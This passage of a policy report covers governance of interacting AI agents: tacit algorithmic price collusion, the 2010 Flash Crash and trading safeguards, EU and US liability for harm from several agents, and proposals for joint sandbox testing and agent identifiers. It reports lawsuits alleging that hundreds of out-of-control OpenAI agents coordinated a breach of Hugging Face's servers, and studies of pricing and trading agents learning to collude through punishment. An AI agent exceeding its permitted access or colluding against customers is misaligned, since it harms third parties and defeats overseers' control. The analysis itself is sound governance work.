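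A CMA research paper of 9 March dealt mainly with consumers. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), it warned of "agentic collusion", in which companies' autonomous agents weaken competition as they optimise prices. The paper also said that consumer law applies whether a person or an agent deals with the customer. That could help a customer whom an agent had misled about a price, but it might not help one who was charged a high price without being misled.

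The UK has one power that could apply to agents with no contact. In a market investigation, the CMA may be able to remedy harmful coordination without showing that the companies had any common understanding. The table compares this power with the other rules.

| Rule | Competitors use the same tool | The tool pools their confidential data | Independent agents react to public prices |
|---|---|---|---|
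| US Sherman Act, Section 1 | Only with an agreement | Can support a claim of agreement | None |
| RealPage settlement | Some design limits, for RealPage only | Named, for RealPage only | None |
| California's AB 325 | Named, but only with conspiracy or coercion | Same | None |
| New York's rent law | Named for housing, but partly blocked | Same | None |
| EU Article 101 | Only with a concerted practice or agreement | General | Probably none |
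| UK competition law | Only with a concerted practice or agreement | General | After the event, through a market investigation |

### Should tacit algorithmic collusion be illegal?

One argument for a ban is that a customer who pays $50 instead of $33.33 loses the same amount whether the sellers met in secret or their programs reacted to each other. The old practical objection to a ban is also weaker for software than for people. A judge can't make a shopkeeper forget a rival's price, but can order a company to change how its program uses that price. The design terms in the RealPage settlement are orders of this general kind. An investigator can also run a copy of a program thousands of times to see how it responds to a price cut.

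Defining the offence is much harder. A ban on responding to rivals' prices would make it illegal to match a discount, which is ordinary competition. A ban on retaliation would miss the sellers in the example above, who never retaliate, and many of the programs Frick studied. It might also punish a company for starting a price war, which benefits customers.

Hartline and colleagues have proposed auditing a pricing algorithm's results instead of its reasoning, an approach set out in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). As *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* describes their definition, pricing is not collusive if it is roughly the best response to what the rival does. In the example, a seller that charges $50 fails because it could have earned 12.5% more at $37.50, while a seller that charges $33.33 passes. The audit works whether the high price comes from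 an agreement, a learned threat or a mistake.

Its weakness is that the auditor has to know how much a seller would have sold at prices it never charged. If cutting the price by a dollar would have won two more sales, the seller gave up 12.5% of its profit. If it would have won 1.5, the seller gave up about 4%, and if it would have won one, nothing. If two sellers always moved their prices together, the auditor could not tell from their records which figure is right. The auditor could require each seller to vary its prices at random times, but that would be a considerable burden on a small shop.

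A seller that overcharged through incompetence would also fail the audit. That is a good reason not to punish failure with fines or prison sentences, but a weaker reason not to order the seller to fix its program, since customers benefit from the fix whatever caused the overcharging.

Lawmakers who wanted a financial penalty could choose a fixed fine or damages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* points out that damages grow with the overcharge, while a fixed fine doesn't. A large chain could treat a fixed fine as a cost of doing business. But to set damages, a court would still have to estimate the competitive price, which is the same problem the auditor faces.

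Changing the software has limits too. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes a learning rule that removes collusion sustained by threats. A company can apply the rule using only its rivals' visible actions. But because the rule targets threats, it would not correct two sellers that misjudge demand in the same way.

On present evidence, a general ban on tacit algorithmic collusion would be premature, because neither companies nor courts could reliably tell when someone had broken it. A power to investigate markets, like the UK's, is easier to justify because it lets an authority focus on markets with few sellers and persistently high prices, and order changes without first deciding whether anyone is to blame. But an investigation can take well over a year, and customers keep paying the high prices until it ends.

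## What do financial-market rules show about governing interacting algorithms?

A stock or futures exchange can stop trading within seconds, whereas a competition authority may need more than a year to change how a market works. Programs built by rival firms have traded with one another on exchanges for decades, so financial regulators have long experience of programs interacting badly. Regulators tightened many of the rules after US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes one afternoon in May 2010.

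### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, worries about government debt in Europe had been pushing US share prices down all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), states that a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company was selling about $4.1 billion worth of them to protect itself against losses on shares it owned.

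The company used a program set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company had used several programs and some manual trading, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

The program's rule became dangerous when other programs reacted to it. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much, probably bought the first contracts. They soon began reselling them, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster. If traders passed 10,000 contracts back and forth in a minute, a program following a 9% rule would sell 900 more in the next minute, even though no new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts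 but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, so the fall spread to the stock market. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and kept selling as it rose, finishing the other 40,000 by about 2:51. The sale alone therefore can't explain the crash, because its effect depended on how other traders were behaving.

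Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Trading firms' own automatic pauses stopped their programs when prices moved too far, and many firms then stayed out of the market. Orders to sell at any price met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels.

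Each firm's pause protected that firm, but because the firms paused at different times, too few buyers were left. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, compares this to a stadium crowd, where everyone can see the field when all stand or all sit, but not when only half stand. Berman points out that Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, because traders were not confident enough to buy them even when they were down 23%.

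### Who caused the crash?

In *Crash Cart*, the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said of the joint report, "There was no one culprit." But in 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the crash by "spoofing". A spoofer places orders that they plan to cancel before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand.

According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program placed false sell orders worth $170 million to more than $200 million on the day of the 2010 flash crash, which made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini order book. Sarao admitted to contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed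 for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to a year of home detention.

Sarao's guilt is clear, but the link to the crash is doubtful. He cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash, or that anyone could have foreseen such a result. Their findings support the joint report's explanation but don't rule out that some trading programs reacted to the false orders.

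A law against spoofing can punish one trader after the event, but it would not have stopped the fund's legal sale from having the same effect.

### How price bands and halts work

US exchanges now limit how far a share's price can move within a few minutes. After a pilot with simpler trading pauses, the SEC approved the current system, the Limit Up/Limit Down Plan (LULD Plan), as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. A data processor sets a reference price by averaging the prices of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. For shares in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 that closed above $3 the day before, the limit is 5% above or below the reference price for most of the trading day and 10% in the last 25 minutes.

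Suppose Accenture's reference price is $40. The band extends 5%, or $2, on either side, so nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel their orders within that time, trading continues normally. Otherwise, the share's main exchange halts trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can extend the halt by another five. The band makes sales at one cent, like those in 2010, impossible during normal hours.

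The trading halt gives people time to check whether a price is real and buyers time to return. It also stops programs from reacting to each other's latest trades. Every exchange applies the same price band, so they all pause at the same time, whereas in 2010 firms paused separately.

It is less certain that the five-second halt ended the Flash Crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a major share fund had been arriving increasingly late. Shortly after the halt, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reporting system began to label trades as late. The recovery began at about the same time. Traders may have returned because the labels let them tell again which prices were current, or the halt and the labels may both have been necessary. An advisory committee thought the halt had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another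 Flash Crash*.

There is more evidence for the later bands because they have operated for years. The exchanges say studies during the trial showed that the bands reduced volatility, and the SEC agreed when it made them permanent.

### Limits before an order reaches the market

Other controls apply to individual orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which makes brokers with direct access to an exchange responsible for the orders they send, including their customers' orders. Their systems must reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look mistaken in price or size. *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, also quotes the wider aim that brokers must not endanger other traders or "the stability of the financial system". A broker therefore has to consider harm to the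 whole market, even though it controls only its own orders.

In the EU, trading firms have similar duties under Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on trading in securities. The ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, lists the main checks:

- Price collars reject orders too far from a reference price.
- Value and volume limits reject orders that are too large.
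- Message limits stop a program from flooding an exchange with orders and cancellations.
- Throttles stop a strategy from repeating itself too many times without human approval.

A trader must not be able to override these limits alone. If a program splits a large order into small ones, the limits must apply to the total as well as to each part. The limit on the total matters in a case like the fund's sale, where each part could look harmless. But it would have stopped that sale only if it had been set below 75,000 contracts, and the fund intended to sell that many. A price collar might not have helped either, because the reference price can fall along with the market.

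Firms also need a kill function, which cancels all of their outstanding orders at once. They must test their programs before use and after any material change, and high-frequency traders must keep a time-ordered record of every order and cancellation. Article 48 requires exchanges and other trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply and to reject orders beyond set limits. Venues must also give firms somewhere to test their programs and make them label algorithm-generated orders.

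ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and to check whether many small adjustments have added up to a material change. CERRE suggested a similar check for the AI Act. But the required stress test checks whether a firm's systems can process twice their recent peak volume, not how rival programs would respond. If the mutual fund's program had passed such a test, that would have revealed little about the risk of a crash.

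Rules also need enforcement. After another flash crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national authorities reviewed firms' controls. Most firms had controls, but their methods differed widely and were not always robust.

### Stopping a program without understanding it

The exchange could halt E-Mini trading at once during the 2010 flash crash because the halt depended only on orders and prices, not on who was selling or why. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash, and researchers were still disputing its cause more than five years later.

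The same controls apply to programs that lawmakers had not imagined, because MiFID II defines algorithmic trading by what a program does, such as choosing an order's price, timing or quantity. An AI agent that places trades is covered even though, as ESMA notes, the law does not specifically mention AI. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for complying with the trading rules. Coverage of a sudden price crash among interacting programs is "general", and the duties apply before any harm occurs.

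This approach relies on four conditions:

- **Trades pass through a central venue.** The E-Mini traded on one exchange, which could stop every trade. The CFTC collected its order data within a few weeks, according to Berman, while the SEC's team needed three months to combine the data from many stock markets. A common plan now lets those markets act together.
- **Somebody can identify the participants.** A broker has to know whose credit limit applies, and an exchange has to know which firm's orders to cancel.
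- **Trouble shows in something measurable.** Prices are public and change at once, but somebody still has to choose a threshold. Market-wide circuit breakers existed in 2010, and none of them triggered during the crash, as the joint report's lessons in Benzinga's *SEC Report* point out.
- **Somebody has the power to stop the activity.** An exchange can stop matching orders without the consent of the firms that sent them.

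Many other AI agents interact without a central venue or a public price, so it is unclear how far halts could work for them.

### What halts and limits miss

A price band can fail to stop a large but gradual fall. Suppose a share is traded steadily and loses 1% every minute. Its current price is about 2.5% below its average over the previous five minutes. The reference price can lag a little more, because it changes only when the new average differs by at least 1%, but the current price stays less than 3.5% below it, within the 5% band. After half an hour, the share has lost 26% without a halt. This is partly deliberate, because a price should be able to fall on bad news, but a slow chain reaction between programs could produce the same pattern.

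The bands also apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. With overnight trading about to expand, the exchanges proposed temporary bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC published the proposal for comment in June (*Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The overnight limit would generally be 20%, so a $40 share could fall to $32. The exchanges left out the hours just after 4 a.m. because companies often publish results then, and prices need room to move in response.

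Limits on single orders have the opposite weakness, because they can leave the combined orders of many firms unchecked. Suppose 200 firms each have a limit of $20 million per order and use the same AI model. If a news story leads the model to sell, the firms could offer $4 billion of shares at once, almost as much as the fund sold in 2010, without breaking their limits. A price band might stop the resulting fall in prices, but only after it had begun.

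Recent guidance does little about this risk. In the AI section of its February 2026 briefing, ESMA advises supervisors to check how each firm accounts for AI in its annual review, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. That section does not discuss firms sharing a model or programs colluding. The briefing is not binding, and it confirms that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act.

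### Collusion that keeps prices calm

Trading programs can also harm a market by moving prices too little. Suppose two traders discover that a share priced at $100 is really worth $103, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 1,000 shares, the price rises to $102, and each earns $1,000. If each buys only 750, the price stops at $101.50 and each earns $1,125. The people who sell to them receive less, and the share price reflects less of what the traders know.

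Each trader has an incentive to cheat. If one buys 1,125 shares while the other buys 750, the one who buys more earns about $1,266. The restraint will last only if the traders have a reason not to cheat, just as colluding shops need a reason not to undercut each other.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a more realistic version of this market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. According to Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, the traders are programs that use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the early experiments on shop prices. The programs learned to earn more than they would have under competition "without agreement, communication, or intent".

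The trading programs colluded in two ways, according to a summary in Fair Observer. In some cases, a price movement that suggested cheating triggered a punishment, such as a period of aggressive trading that reduced profits for all. In others, the programs shared a learning bias. For example, programs that try a bold strategy, lose money through bad luck and never try it again can all end up trading too cautiously.

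Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. This is a reasonable point about competition law, but the people who sold at $101.50 instead of $102 still received less. As with the pricing experiments, it is still unclear how common such behaviour is in real markets.

If real trading programs collude like this, the controls introduced after the Flash Crash won't reveal it. The colluding traders in the example place smaller orders than honest competitors would, and they move the price by 1.5% instead of 2%. Both movements are well within a 5% band, and the smaller orders are less likely to exceed a limit. To detect the collusion, a regulator would have to estimate how far the price should have moved, which requires knowing what the traders knew about the share's real value.

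## Who is liable when no single system malfunctioned?

Trading halts limit harm while it is happening, whereas liability law mainly decides who pays for it afterwards. To get compensation, a person normally has to prove that they suffered damage, that the defendant was careless or its product was defective, and that the carelessness or defect caused the damage. Damage is usually easy to prove, but the other two are much harder if several AI agents contributed and each worked as designed.

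### Three agents and a burst pipe

Suppose a family buys three AI agents from different companies. The heating agent lowers the temperature from 19°C to 9°C when nobody is home. The tariff agent switches the heating off while electricity is expensive, which can cool the house by 6 degrees. The ventilation agent opens vents when the air is damp, which can cool it by another 4. One winter weekend all three act at once, the temperature falls to 19 − 10 − 6 − 4 = −1°C, and a frozen pipe bursts. The flood causes €30,000 of damage.

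Any two of the agents would have left the house at 3°C or warmer. Each company may have tested its agent carefully in an ordinary house, and each product is safe by itself, so it is hard to call any of the companies careless or any of the products defective.

Causation is easier to prove in this case. Lawyers usually start with the "but-for" test, under which a defendant's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The conduct of all three agents meets that test.

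The test fails when more agents contribute than the harm requires. In the earlier blackout example, the agents of firms A, B and C added 400, 350 and 250 megawatts of demand at once. Suppose the local equipment fails whenever demand jumps by more than 500 megawatts. The jump would still have been 600 megawatts without firm A, 650 without B and 750 without C. Each firm can truthfully argue that the blackout would have happened without it, so under the test none of them caused it.

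### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date in May from one day later. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, according to the text published on Lexaris. The new rules may also cover an older agent if an update or its own learning changes it substantially, because the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new.

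Article 4 lists software as a product, and the preamble confirms that this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet. A company that is a provider under the AI Act is a manufacturer under the directive. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially.

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, and only certain kinds: death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. This includes the damage to the family's flooded house. Purely financial losses are excluded, so the directive doesn't cover a customer who overpays because pricing agents colluded. It also doesn't cover a company when somebody else's agents break into its servers. Coverage is therefore "after the event" for some victims of interacting agents and "none" for the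 rest.

### When an agent counts as defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and two that the directive lists are important for agents.

One factor is how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the preamble, a company that builds a product able to start acting in unexpected ways should still have to answer for any harm this causes. This is stricter than the AI Act's duty to manage reasonably foreseeable risks, because a company can't escape liability merely by showing that it didn't expect its agent's behaviour. However, this statement appears in the preamble, and a claimant must still satisfy the test in Article 7.

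The other is how further products could foreseeably affect the agent, if customers are likely to use them "together with the product", for instance by connecting them. The preamble's example is a smart home, which fits the family's case. The heating agent's maker should expect customers to own a tariff agent too, and a court could decide that a safe heating agent keeps a house above freezing when another device cuts its power.

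This wording is less useful when the agents operate independently. Nobody uses firm A's energy agents "together with" firm B's, even though the two fleets share a power grid. The wording also concerns the effects of other products on the allegedly defective one. The ventilation agent's maker could reply that nothing interfered with its product, and that the harm came from what its product did to the house. A court could still consider that effect, because the list is not exhaustive.

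### Help with proof

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. None of the three household agents malfunctioned, so the family would have to show that one of them broke such a rule, or rely on another presumption.

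In complicated cases, Article 10(4) requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them despite disclosure, and can show that they are likely. The European Parliament and Council explain that the claimant need not describe how an AI system works or prove that the difficulty exists. The defendant can still rebut the presumption.

This helps if evidence points to one agent, but less if it points to the group. Suppose it is clear from the logs that one of the three agents was defective, but not which one. If each is equally likely to be the defective one, the probability for each is one in three. The directive doesn't define "likely", but a court that requires a probability above 50% would not presume that any particular agent was defective.

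Disclosure is similarly limited, because Article 9 covers the parties to the case and leaves evidence from anyone else to national law. The family may not get the ventilation agent's records if it sues only the heating agent's maker.

### Defects in several products

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. The victim can demand the full €30,000 from any of them, and the company that pays can seek a contribution from the others under national law. Under Article 13, a company owes no less when a third party's act contributed to the damage. If only the tariff agent was defective, its maker would probably owe the whole sum, even though two products without defects also helped freeze the pipe.

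But joint liability applies only to parties who are already liable, so the family still has to establish a defect in at least one product. If each of the three products is as safe as people can expect, the danger of combining them does not make any of them defective.

The directive comes closer to treating a group as one product when one agent is a component of another. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it integrated or agreed to connect, and the component's maker is liable too. This could help a victim if a faulty language model caused an agent to do harm, because different companies may supply the model and the agent, as Nannini and colleagues note. The makers of the household agents could avoid the rule because, according to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

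The family's own conduct may also reduce its compensation, for example if it negligently failed to install an update that would have kept the heating on.

### The defence that nobody could have known

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Courts use the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. The relevant period includes the time after release during which the manufacturer still controlled the product, for instance because it could send updates.

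This defence is probably weak for failures that researchers have already published, such as price collusion or copies of a model that all act at once. It is more plausible for an unprecedented interaction between particular products. But a company whose engineers could have found the problem with an expensive test would struggle to call it undiscoverable, because Article 11 refers to the state of knowledge, not the cost of testing. Member states can also remove the defence by keeping older national rules or passing new ones for specific types of product.

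Another defence applies if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. If the ventilation agent went on sale a year after the heating agent, the heating agent's maker could argue that its product was safe until then. The defence fails if the defect is the lack of an update needed to maintain safety and the maker was able to supply one. The directive doesn't require makers to issue updates, but they may be liable for harm caused by failing to do so.

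### What is left to national law

Claims outside the directive depend mainly on the law of each member state. These include claims by businesses, claims for financial loss alone and claims against a careless user of an agent. Most require proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

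The withdrawn proposal would have done little for the family, which can already show what each agent did but still has to show that somebody was careless. It would have helped a business more if that business could prove carelessness but not trace its effect through a complicated system. Such a business now depends on whatever help with proof its national courts offer.

### American negligence and product liability

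In the US, a claimant suing for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was a foreseeable result. Strict product liability doesn't require carelessness, but the claimant must prove a manufacturing defect, a defective design or an inadequate warning. In many states, a claimant alleging a defective design must show that a safer one was feasible. As a safer design, the family could point to a single line of code that would keep the heating on below 5°C.

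American courts have not settled whether software is a product under product liability law. Lawyers are testing the question in cases about single chatbots rather than agents that affect one another. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* describes a suit in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide accuse OpenAI of negligence and defective design. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses product liability theories in another case over a user's suicide.

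States also differ on joint liability. In California, a defendant who is partly to blame may have to pay all of a victim's economic loss, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Other states limit each defendant to its own share of everything, so the victim may not recover the share of a defendant that is bankrupt.

American courts have relaxed the rules on causation for some kinds of group harm. These exceptions fit interacting agents to different degrees:

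- **One of several careless people did it.** In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, who couldn't prove whose pellet had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. The rule would not help the family if only one of its three agents was defective, because the makers of the other two did nothing wrong.
- **Many companies sold the same harmful product.** *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned a pregnancy drug from about 200 manufacturers. The court let victims recover from each company according to its share of the market. Applied to the blackout, this would divide €1 million of damage into €400,000 for firm A, €350,000 for B and €250,000 for C. But few courts have extended the rule beyond that drug, and it was designed for victims who couldn't identify the maker of the pills, not for companies that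 all contributed.
- **Many small contributions add up.** Courts have held several polluters responsible for fouling a river even though no single factory's waste would have done so. Many courts also accept a "substantial factor" in place of a but-for cause. This is the closest match to the blackout. Firm A's 40% of the demand would probably count as substantial, but one household's 5 kilowatts would not.

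The pollution cases help a victim more when a few companies run large fleets of agents than when thousands of people each run one.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who must pay for harm caused by interacting AI agents. Two lawsuits in California over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may produce the first relevant decisions.

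A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a system, or causing access to it, without permission. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. What OpenAI knew may decide the case, because knowing that agents are misbehaving is different from knowing that they are entering Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

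The group also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the simplest excuse for emergent behaviour, but a defendant can still dispute causation or fault. If agents from ten companies had attacked together, each company could still blame the other nine.

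The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, describes coordinated action by hundreds of agents and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state argues that this type of event was foreseeable, but doesn't claim that OpenAI should have predicted the message board or the choice of victim.

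Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces.

A nuisance claim suits group behaviour because the court can look at the total effect of the company's testing instead of examining each agent separately. Even if California wins, the decision may not settle much about agents from different companies, because OpenAI ran every agent in the attack and the court will not have to divide responsibility between firms.

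### Can anyone tell which agent was responsible?

Courts that divide responsibility need evidence about what each agent contributed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could provide this evidence. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three human experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

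Zhang and colleagues use a version of the but-for test. They call a mistake a "decisive error" if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, only the earliest counts.

The researchers tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly pick the half containing the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. On a hand-built system with long logs, the best method found the right step 8.77% of the time. The human experts needed about 84 hours in total for their annotations and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them.

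These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and methods have improved since. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports the best step-level results on the same failures, using a method that traces how an error spreads from one agent to the next. Every method it compares is still much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

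Other researchers have questioned the search for a single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores explanations for each step that helped cause a failure, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in a newer collection have several acceptable answers. Allowing for several causes is closer to how courts think about causation. If the heating agent in the burst-pipe case had acted a minute before the other two, the rule of choosing the earliest error would blame it alone, and a one-minute lead is a poor reason to make its maker pay for all the damage.

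The case might not fit Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because they look for a mistake and no household agent made one. Their methods also start from a complete log. After a failure between rival companies' agents, a court might have to order several firms to hand over their records before anyone could use these methods.

### Who would pay for the pipe

The outcome for the family depends on which liability rule applies and on a few facts. Suppose customers had warned the tariff agent's maker about dangerously cold houses and the maker did nothing. Suppose also that a court finds the heating and tariff agents defective because neither had a minimum temperature, but finds the ventilation agent safe.

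| Rule | Who pays the €30,000 | If nobody was careless and no product was defective |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The tariff agent's maker | The family bears the loss |
| Strict liability for defects, as in the EU directive | The heating or tariff agent's maker, which can then seek a contribution from the other | The family bears the loss |
| Liability shared by everyone who contributed | Heating €15,000, tariff €9,000, ventilation €6,000 | The same three payments |

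The last rule, which is hypothetical, divides the bill according to how much each agent cooled the house. It is the only one of the three that compensates the family when every agent worked as designed. However, it makes the ventilation agent's maker pay even though its product was safe. The division is also debatable. Removing any one agent would have saved the pipe, so equal payments of €10,000 would be just as logical.

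Dividing liability among the makers can also weaken their incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose such a flood happens in one home in 10,000, so the expected damage is €3 per home, and any one of the makers could prevent it for €1.20 per home. A maker that expected to pay for all the damage would spend the €1.20. If each maker expected to pay a third, none would act alone, because spending €1.20 would save it only €1. Under the unequal division in the table, the heating agent's maker would save €1.50, so it would have a reason to fix the problem.

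A public compensation fund could pay the family without blaming anyone. The directive allows member states to use or create such schemes for victims of defective products when no liable company can pay, but it doesn't require them to. It also leaves them free to run schemes for people harmed by products that were not defective, as some already do for medicines.

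## What governance could cover behaviour that nobody predicted?

A compensation fund could pay for the family's burst pipe, but it would not prevent the next one. Some precautions can prevent harm that nobody predicted. A $200 price limit would have ended the booksellers' spiral whatever had caused it. For groups of AI agents, the main proposals are to look for harmful interactions sooner, base rules on what the group does, and let somebody slow or stop the group when a measured quantity goes too high.

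### Testing agents together

The most direct way to learn what agents do together is to run them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of their environment where mistakes do no damage. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents that can do very little, then adding agents and capabilities as testers gain confidence. Testers should also introduce faults deliberately, such as removing an agent halfway through a task or corrupting a message, to see whether the group contains the fault or spreads it.

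Such a test can reveal a failure that nobody predicted. If someone had run the three household agents together through a simulated winter, the temperature would have fallen to −1°C in the test before it did in the family's house. The tester would have had to record the temperature, but not to guess that three sensible ways of saving energy could combine to freeze a pipe.

When the agents belong to different companies, a marketplace or a contract can require the companies to test them together in a shared sandbox. Reid and colleagues give an example of a misunderstanding that this could catch. A buyer's agent fills in a standard order form with "coffee", "18" and "03-07-2026". Its company wants 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent arranges 18 crates for 3 July. The buyer could not find this problem by testing its agent against a copy of itself, because both would read the form the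 same way.

But a sandbox soon stops resembling the real world. A booking agent may pass its tests alongside a handful of other agents and, six months later, compete with dozens for the same few places. Rare failures also take many runs to find. If a group of agents fails in 1 of every 100 runs on average, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

No test can therefore certify a group of agents as safe. Testing agents together is still worthwhile, because several failures in the 2026 experiments appeared with only two or three agents, and a company that finds such a failure early can fix it cheaply. Rival sellers would need an independent host for a shared sandbox, because a company that could study a competitor's pricing agent might learn how to collude with it.

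### Identifiers and logs

After a failure, investigators need to know whose agents took part and what each one did. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems outside the agents, partly for this purpose. Nugteren draws on their work to recommend that agents carry verifiable identifiers and that companies keep structured logs of interactions, with more detail where the risk is higher.

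An identifier is a digital credential that links an agent to the person or company responsible for it. Each company also signs the log of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic key, so that others can check who wrote the log and whether anyone has altered it. The signature commits the company to one version of events but, as Reid and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the recorded actions happened.

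Identifiers would also make it harder for one agent to pose as many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If a marketplace ranks sellers by the number of agents that recommend them, one owner can create hundreds of agents to recommend each other. If identifiers show who owns each agent, the marketplace can count those recommendations as one.

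The obvious objection to identifiers is that troublemakers will not carry them. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but someone running an agent on a private computer has no such issuer, and no authority can make every agent in the world take part. Identifiers are also hard to withdraw, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check them.

Services can refuse unidentified agents or limit what they may do. Since January 2026, Mastercard has offered a system for card payments in Australia that lets the shop and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Reid and colleagues also point to Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues free security certificates to websites. Its certificates became almost universal without a central authority requiring them. No comparable issuer exists for agents, and nobody has yet taken on creating one.

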